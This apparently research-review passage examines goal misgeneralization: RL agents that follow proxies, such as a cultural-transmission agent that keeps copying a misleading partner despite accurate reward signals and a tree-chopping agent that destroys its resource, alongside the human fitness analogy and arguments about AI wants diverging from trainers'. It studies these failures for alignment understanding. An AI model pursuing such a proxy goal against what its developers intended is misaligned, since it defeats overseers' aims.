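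Further training can sometimes correct a proxy, but only if the learner can still change and there is still reward to earn. In a second grid, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees and never stopped updating its weights. New trees appeared more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always helped, so it learned to chop as fast as it could. It then cut down nearly everything, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to leave some trees standing. When the minimum regrowth rate was set to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover.

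### An agent that followed the wrong partner

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes how a DeepMind team trained an agent to learn from others. The agent is the best case for comparison with RL-squared because it could see its rewards and had a memory, yet still followed a proxy. It moves through a simulated 3D world and has to visit several colored spheres in a repeating order that changes between tasks. The first sphere always gives 1 point. After that, each correct sphere adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts 1. With five spheres there are 24 possible cycles, and two of them are correct, one the reverse of the other.

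During training, the agent often shared the world with a partner that knew the order. The partner would disappear and return, so the agent did best if it followed the partner, remembered the route, and repeated it alone. The outer loop gave no reward for following itself. At test the weights were fixed, and the agent's memory was an LSTM that received the agent's past reward as an input. The team took this arrangement from the two RL-squared papers of 2016.

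The agent became very good at copying its partner. In 1,000 test trials where the partner showed one of the two correct directions, every cycle the agent completed went in that direction.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, and the agent still followed it. After the first sphere, each wrong visit lowered the score by one point, so an agent that followed the anti-expert to ten spheres would end with −8. Across 100 test worlds with five spheres, the agent scored far below a random policy. Standing still or wandering would usually have earned 0 or 1.

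The reward input was accurate throughout, so false rewards had not deceived the agent. The agent was not pursuing the reward input either, because the input kept showing losses that it could have stopped by standing still. The result therefore counts against both reward and the reward signal as the agent's target, whereas the inverted display could not count against both. The remaining candidate is a proxy, something like following the demonstration.

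The agent still found its way around obstacles and kept up with its partner, so it had not simply broken down. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down for comparison, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure.

The agent didn't need to find the correct order to avoid losing points, so inability does not fully explain the result. But it could not solve these tasks without a partner, and might never have found the order even if it had stopped following the anti-expert. It is therefore reasonable to object to calling the whole result goal misgeneralization, since the agent may have lacked the ability to do what its trainers intended.

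Another test addresses the objection more directly. The team that built the agent had a partner show the correct route for 900 steps and then switch to a wrong one, and the agent kept following the partner. In other tests, when the partner disappeared after showing a correct route, the agent could repeat that route alone. So the agent seems to have had the knowledge and skill to keep earning points, but followed its partner instead.

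The learner also repeated wrong routes after the partner had gone, so it probably wasn't only trying to stay close to the partner. Its behavior fits either a goal of reproducing what the partner had shown or a fixed belief that the partner's route must be right, whatever the losses. These two explanations predict the same choices, as in the case of the light that had never been wrong.

The team found one unit in the network that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether the sphere added or subtracted a point. One would expect this if the network tracked the agent's progress along a route more than its score. But this is only one unit, and others may have represented the reward.

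The agent's training explains much of the failure, which *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* calls unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts. The partner was a cue, like the light above the arm, and it had been right between 99 and 100 percent of the time. Losses while following a partner must have been rare, and the best response was to carry on, so the outer loop had little opportunity to produce an agent that would treat such losses as evidence against the partner.

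A simpler version of the training had a different result. In small, flat worlds with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow its partner, then to remember the route, and finally to discover the order by trial and error. By the end it was more efficient and no longer needed the partner, so the same kind of network could learn from its own rewards. In the main experiment, the agent never reached this last stage because the training program made the worlds harder as it got better at copying, which kept copying more useful than experimenting.

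Besides increasing reward, the outer loop trained the network to predict where its partner was, and agents trained without this extra task failed to learn to use the partner. The designers had deliberately directed the network's attention to what became its proxy. This weakens the result as evidence about what selection for reward alone would produce, although human infants are also born with a tendency to attend to other people's movements.

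Both teams recommend training with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, so that the agent learns whom to copy. Neither reports having tried this on the agent. The bandit calculation suggests that it could work if bad partners were common enough to affect the outer loop's updates. It also suggests that an agent that learned not to copy bad partners might still rely completely on some other feature that had always been reliable in training.

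The cultural-transmission agent is especially useful because nobody designed it to fail in this way. Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and they caution that such examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. One accidental case shows that a learner with accurate rewards in its memory can ignore them and follow a proxy. To estimate how common this is, researchers would need to vary many features that stayed fixed in training, without selecting the ones they expect to cause failures.

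## Whether humans relate to fitness in the same way

The argument from evolution compares trained networks with people, so it depends on a claim about people that also needs evidence. The claim has four premises:

1. Natural selection favored fitness.
2. It built animals that learn from internal rewards, such as the taste of food, relief from pain and attachment to children.
3. The environment then changed much faster than genes could.
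4. People still pursue those rewards, now at a cost to their fitness.

Low birth rates alone don't establish the fourth premise, though they are the usual evidence for it. If a couple with two well-educated children had more great-grandchildren than a couple with six children, having fewer children would increase fitness.

### What selection leaves behind

The first premise is a claim about the past, though it is easy to misread as one about purposes. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) explains that calling a trait an adaptation means that selection produced it in an environment with certain features that lasted long enough to matter. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) adds that present conditions can't explain how today's organisms are built. When animals behave in ways that help them reproduce, they do so because they inherited mechanisms that used to have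 this effect and because their surroundings still resemble the old ones.

An equation named after George Price describes one generation of selection. If offspring inherit a trait faithfully,

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is an individual's number of offspring, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Suppose half of a population likes sweet food and averages 2.2 offspring, while the other half averages 1.8. The covariance is 0.1 and w̄ is 2, so the preference spreads from 50 to 55 percent of the population. If sweet food later becomes harmful, the covariance turns negative and the preference becomes rarer over the generations, but each person born with it still likes sweets.

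Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the difference with taste. If taste adjusted to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. But taste still favors calories, which used to be the scarce part of the diet.

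An organism can be an "executer" and still have goals, just as a chess program only executes instructions but still searches for good moves. People plan for years to get things they want, which is compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's point as long as those plans don't aim at fitness.

### Rewards that stand in for fitness

People who lack an internal reward show what it contributes. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* collects cases of people who feel little or no pain. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with mutations that reduce pain, regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework and almost waited too long to get treatment for a damaged hip. People who feel no pain at all can die from accumulated injuries.

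Even accurate information about damage is a poor substitute for pain, because it lacks pain's force. The essay cites the leprosy surgeon Paul Brand's account of an attempt to build gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned patients who had lost feeling. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. After the developers added electric shocks, Brand saw patients switch the device off, do the dangerous thing and switch it on again.

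Attachment to children works in a similar way. Parents care for a child without calculating how many genes they share, and adoptive parents become attached to children who are genetically unrelated to them. Parental care also responds to local conditions. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) reviews research on hunter-gatherers and reports that !Kung parents consciously weigh the dangers of letting their children forage. How much food children collect also depends on how easy and how risky it is to get.

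### How wealth stopped producing children

For the third premise, Kaplan and colleagues describe how the link between rewards and fitness may have weakened. For most of human history, people stored nearly all of their wealth as energy in their bodies. A woman's chance of conceiving depended on her food supply, her workload and how long she breastfed, so families that were good at getting food would tend to have more surviving children, whether or not they planned to. Under these conditions, people who tried to secure as many resources as possible for themselves and their children would also increase their fitness.

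Wealth held as land, cattle or money has no such automatic effect. Agriculture began only about 10,000 years ago, and competitive wage labor in large cities is far more recent. As medicine improved, more children survived, so parents could expect to pay for each child's whole upbringing. Employers also paid educated workers more. Kaplan and colleagues argue that parents evolved a psychology for investing in their children's skills, which now leads people to have fewer children and spend more on each.

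The timing suggests that modern contraception did not start the decline. Fertility began to fall noticeably around the beginning of the 19th century in France and between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America, but the contraceptive pill arrived only in the 1960s. More effective birth control probably made small families easier to achieve, but people had already begun to limit their families.

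*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several competing evolutionary explanations. One emphasizes that contraception separated sex from reproduction. Another, from Kaplan and colleagues, is that wage labor gave parents almost unlimited scope to invest in each child. Both classify low fertility as maladaptive. The first implies that people kept their desire for sex but found a way to avoid its usual result, and the second implies that they kept investing in their children when this no longer led to more descendants.

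### Whether small families pay off later

Limiting family size could once increase fitness. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the 18th and 19th centuries, and reported evidence of a trade-off between the number of children a woman had and how well those children reproduced. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers have argued that low fertility may be adaptive today too, if the economic rewards are large enough. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes, however, that behavioral ecologists have tended to infer from low fertility and widespread childlessness that people in industrial societies don't maximize fitness. Settling the dispute requires counting later descendants.

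In 1995, Kaplan's group published an early test based on interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, conducted between 1990 and 1993. Men with smaller families tended to have better-educated children with higher incomes, but those children did not have more children themselves. Kaplan and colleagues describe the sample as representative, but Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, call it opportunistic and point out that such studies followed descendants for only one generation.

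Goodman and colleagues followed them for much longer. They began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find their biological descendants up to the end of 2009. They traced 96 percent of the original group. Its members had an average of 1.7 children, while their parents had averaged 3.2.

Because the youngest generations were incomplete in 2009, Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's fitness as

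F = Σ (relatedness × expected number of future children)

The sum covers all of the person's living descendants. Each descendant's expected number of future children is multiplied by their relatedness to the person, which is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild, and so on. A grandchild who could still expect two children would add 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, while one past having children would add nothing, though their own children might. The expected numbers came from Swedish birth and death rates in 2009.

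Smaller families did bring social advantages. After adjustment for class and conditions at birth, children from families of one or two had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than children from families of seven or more, and they later had higher incomes. The advantage faded with each generation, but some of it persisted among the original parents' great-grandchildren. The benefits of a small family were greatest for people who were already well off.

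These advantages didn't lead to more descendants. Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had, with no peak or flattening even among the largest families. The number of children that would have maximized fitness was therefore far above the average of 1.7. People who grew up in families of seven or more had slightly higher estimated fitness than those from the smallest families, by 0.12 standard deviations. If large families had badly damaged their children's chances of reproducing, these people's fitness should have been lower.

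This is good evidence for the fourth premise, though it comes from one region of a country with an unusually strong welfare state. Where the state does less, wealth might matter more for survival. The estimate also counts only direct descendants, so it misses the part of fitness that comes from helping other relatives. An aunt who helped raise six nieces could have higher fitness than the estimate indicates. But such help would reverse the conclusion only if it produced many additional relatives, and almost every child in this population already survived.

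### What people know and what they intend

People sometimes have fewer children than they want. Kaplan and colleagues propose that delay causes much of the fall in fertility below replacement level, the number of births that keeps a population steady. Educated couples often aim for about two children, but they spend years on training and on finding a reliable partner, then discover they have waited too long. Birth control also prevents most of the unplanned births that would once have made up for this.

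The two causes correspond roughly to two ways a network can fail. A couple that plans for two children when it could raise six is competently pursuing something other than fitness. A couple that wants two but has one has fallen short of its own goal, which is more like a capability failure. Birth rates don't distinguish between the two kinds of couple, just as a network's total reward may not show why it did badly.

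People also differ from the bandit players in what they know. A network that follows an inverted reward display, or a light that has always marked the better arm, may have false beliefs about where reward is. But many people know that contraception prevents births, and some also understand natural selection. If misinformation explained why people don't maximize their fitness, this knowledge should change what they do. A man who wanted to maximize his fitness would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, since other people would raise the children. Few men do this, and most would find it an odd life plan.

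The standard RL-squared agent receives observations, actions and rewards, but no description of the process that set its weights. So even if it represents expected reward, it can't consider that an outer loop selected it for total reward and then decide not to care. An experimenter could give a different kind of agent such a description. A language model, for example, can read about how its developers trained it.

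### Fitness has no sense organ

RL-squared and the human case differ most in what the learner can observe. The learner in RL-squared receives the rewards that the outer loop adds up, but humans have no sense organ that detects fitness. As Gwern's essay notes, some events that matter for fitness happen less than once in a lifetime, and people can never observe how their later descendants do.

People can at least estimate their fitness by counting their children. In the Swedish data, the number of children explained 71 percent of the variation in estimated fitness, and the number of grandchildren explained 94 percent. Part of this agreement arises because the fitness estimate is based on descendants. Even so, these counts would give a person who cared about fitness a decent measure of it, but they change too rarely, and too late, to guide ordinary learning.

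Suppose that in each life an animal meets two kinds of berry, one sweet and one bitter, and can tell them apart by color once it has tasted them. A sweet berry is nourishing with probability 0.75 and a bitter one with probability 0.25. The animal learns only from taste, so it soon settles on the sweet kind and gets about 75 nourishing berries in 100. If the probabilities are reversed, it still settles on the sweet kind, but it gets only about 25 nourishing berries in 100 and no evidence that would lead it to switch. A network that received a report on the nourishment in each berry would switch after eating a few sweet berries that weren't nourishing, as RL-squared does when it meets a bandit with a different good arm.

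A reported number affects behavior only if something makes the agent respond to it, and Brand's patients ignored accurate warnings. RL-squared's reward input influences its choices because the outer loop trained its weights to respond to that input. Selection could in principle have made people respond similarly to the sight of their own children, and to some extent it has, since most parents are delighted by theirs. But selection also produced many other rewards that can outweigh that delight, and several of them come much sooner.

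### A closer model

To represent this, a model needs to separate the quantity that selects learners from the reward they learn from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied a framework for this. In it, a fitness function F scores the agent's whole life, while the agent learns from a separate reward function r. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

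r* = argmax E[ F(life of an agent that learns from r) ]

The average is over the environments the agent might be born into, and argmax means the r that makes this average largest. The best r often differs from fitness, because a learner with a short life may never connect an early action with a distant success. It can do better with a reward for something useful along the way. For instance, an animal that enjoys opening things may already know how to open a nut by the time it first needs to eat one. On this account, a gap between reward and fitness is part of a good design, but it becomes harmful when the environment changes.

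*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) replaces the explicit search for r* with a simulated population. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function with small mutations and learns from it by reinforcement learning throughout its life. Agents that keep up their energy live longer and have more children. Sensible positive rewards for food evolved this way. The selection also resembles nature more closely, because it works through births and deaths in a shared population.

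Gwern's essay describes a more complicated case, in which DeepMind trained teams of agents to play capture-the-flag in a version of the video game Quake. During matches, each agent learned from an internal reward based on points for events such as taking a flag. Between matches, a second process compared the 30 agents and replaced weak ones with copies of strong ones, changing the copies' internal rewards. Only wins determined which agents it copied. An agent could collect many points while its team lost, so the internal reward could reinforce behavior that the second process selected against.

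Either kind of system could be used to run the test that the argument from evolution calls for. An experimenter would let the rewards evolve, freeze them, and then change the environment so that the rewards no longer correlated with fitness. If the agents became very good at earning these rewards while their fitness fell, they would resemble humans more closely than RL-squared agents with an accurate reward input can. They would still differ from humans in one respect, because a person can understand that a goal doesn't serve fitness and pursue it anyway, whereas the agents would have no such understanding.

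### Warning or success

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the human case as a warning about AI. One example in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is artificial sweeteners. People evolved a taste for energy-rich food, then invented a substance that tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who had studied early humans could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a powerful AI's wants will be just as hard to predict from its training and will almost certainly conflict with human wants.

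The evidence supports the first of these expectations better than the second. The Swedish data and the behavior of people who understand contraception make it hard to argue that selection produced fitness-maximizers. But one species can't show how large the gap usually is, and Byrnes and Pope dispute whether evolution is the right comparison for weight training. Human wants aren't arbitrary either. Most people still want food, sex and the company of their children, all of which contributed to fitness in the past. But Yudkowsky and Soares's worry applies even if a system's wants differ only slightly from what it was trained for. A system able to remake its surroundings could satisfy those wants in ways that its trainers would hate, as sweeteners satisfy a taste for sugar without supplying energy.

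Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, draws the opposite conclusion in the 2023 essay *Evolution Solved Alignment*. There are about eight billion humans, far more than any other great ape. If evolution's goal was to produce many copies of human genes, he argues, it has succeeded spectacularly, and it did so because intelligent brains arose.

One problem with this argument is that a head count measures the success of a species, while fitness depends on a gene variant's share of the population, which doesn't rise when everyone has more descendants. Cannell can answer that the head count is more relevant to AI, because developers care whether a system delivers a great deal of what they wanted, whatever its motives. That is a fair point about results, but a proxy can also deliver good results for as long as it stays correlated with the intended goal, so the present population doesn't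 show whether the success will last. Goodman and colleagues noted in 2012 that more than half of the world's population already lived where fertility was below the replacement rate of about 2.1 children per woman. If women everywhere averaged 1.7, each generation would be about 81 percent as large as the one before, and eight billion people would become about one billion after ten generations.

Cannell's case weakens a stronger version of the warning, in which a fast learner drops its outer objective as soon as it becomes capable. Humans have had language, tools and the ability to plan for a very long time, and for nearly all of that time their population grew or held steady. The gap between human behavior and fitness became serious only when several conditions changed together.

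### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, objects to the first premise. His 2023 essay *Genetic Fitness Is a Measure of Selection Strength, Not the Selection Target* argues that selection favors particular traits in particular environments, and that fitness only measures how strongly it does so. In the Price equation, the trait z changes from one generation to the next, and fitness w determines the size and direction of the change. If the selected traits were a liking for sweet food and an attachment to children, people who have both are exactly what selection favored, and they have kept these traits in environments very unlike those in which they evolved. Sotala takes this as a sign that trained dispositions may survive a change of environment fairly well.

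LessWrong's *adaptation executors* supports the first part of this by describing evolution as a historical fact about which ancestors reproduced, which means there is no target to miss. But the practical problem remains. An engineer who trains a system on a score also strengthens whatever traits accompanied high scores, and hopes that these include a concern for what the score was meant to measure. On Sotala's account, the engineer should ask which traits the training strengthened and what they will do in other environments. That is probably a better question than whether the system is "aligned" with its score. The answer could still be bad, because a trait can persist in a new environment and become harmful there, as the human taste for sugar has.

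The comparison with RL-squared is less exact than Sotala's argument might suggest. In RL-squared, experimenters choose total reward as the target, whatever target the network itself ends up with, but nobody chooses a target for evolution.

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't automatically come to seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so an agent rewarded for picking up litter might come to want clean streets, or just to pick up litter, without ever thinking about reward.

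For people, this means the fourth premise is too simple. Parents learned to care about their children partly through pleasure, but most would refuse a drug that made them feel their children were thriving while the children suffered, because they want the children to thrive. So there can be two gaps, one between fitness and the rewards that selection built, and another between those rewards and what a person comes to want. The first could be wide and the second narrow, as when someone eats sweets for the taste, or both could be wide, as when a monk fasts.

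Turner's claim is about what happens by default, and he doesn't deny that an agent could come to seek reward. An RL-squared agent may be more likely to do so than an ordinary agent, because it receives reward as an input and has to use it to learn. Yet the cultural-transmission agent also had that input, and it kept following a partner even though doing so lost it points. So an agent that receives reward as an input can adopt reward as a goal, but it won't necessarily do so.

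### If selection continues after the change

A person's genome is fixed for life, like the frozen weights of a network at test time, but selection still acts on the population. Goodman and colleagues cite studies that found selection for earlier first births in traditional and modern societies, and for lower cholesterol and blood pressure in American women. This is the slow correction that Gwern's essay describes, in which misguided learners eventually give way to more successful lineages.

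How soon this happens depends on how much people differ and how reliably their children inherit the difference. Suppose that 5 percent of a population has a disposition that leads to an average of 3 children, the rest average 1.7, and every child takes after its parents. The odds that a randomly chosen person has the disposition are then

(0.05 / 0.95) × (3 / 1.7)ⁿ

after n generations. It becomes the majority in the sixth generation, or after about 160 years if a generation lasts 27 years. If the disposition leads to an average of only 1.8 children, this takes 52 generations, or about 1,400 years. Real inheritance is much less reliable than this, which would slow the correction down. Culture could also change family size again long before it was complete.

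Gwern argues that companies as a whole improve slowly because successful ones can't copy themselves accurately, even though bankruptcy removes badly run ones. Selection on fertility is likewise less effective to the extent that children don't inherit what made their parents' families large.

Even if selection fully adapted people to the new environment, they might not aim at fitness. It would favor whatever dispositions led to more surviving children there, such as a stronger longing for babies, a dislike of contraception or less interest in a long education. Each of these is another proxy, and a later change in the environment could separate it from fitness. A deliberate concern for fitness would spread only if some people already had it, passed it on, and left more descendants than people who simply loved having children.

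Engineers who keep training a network after its tasks change can correct it much faster than this, as the experiments with updated weights showed. But like evolution, further training raises the score without determining why the network does better. It also has to happen while there is still reward to earn, and the agent that had cut down every tree in its world had none left.
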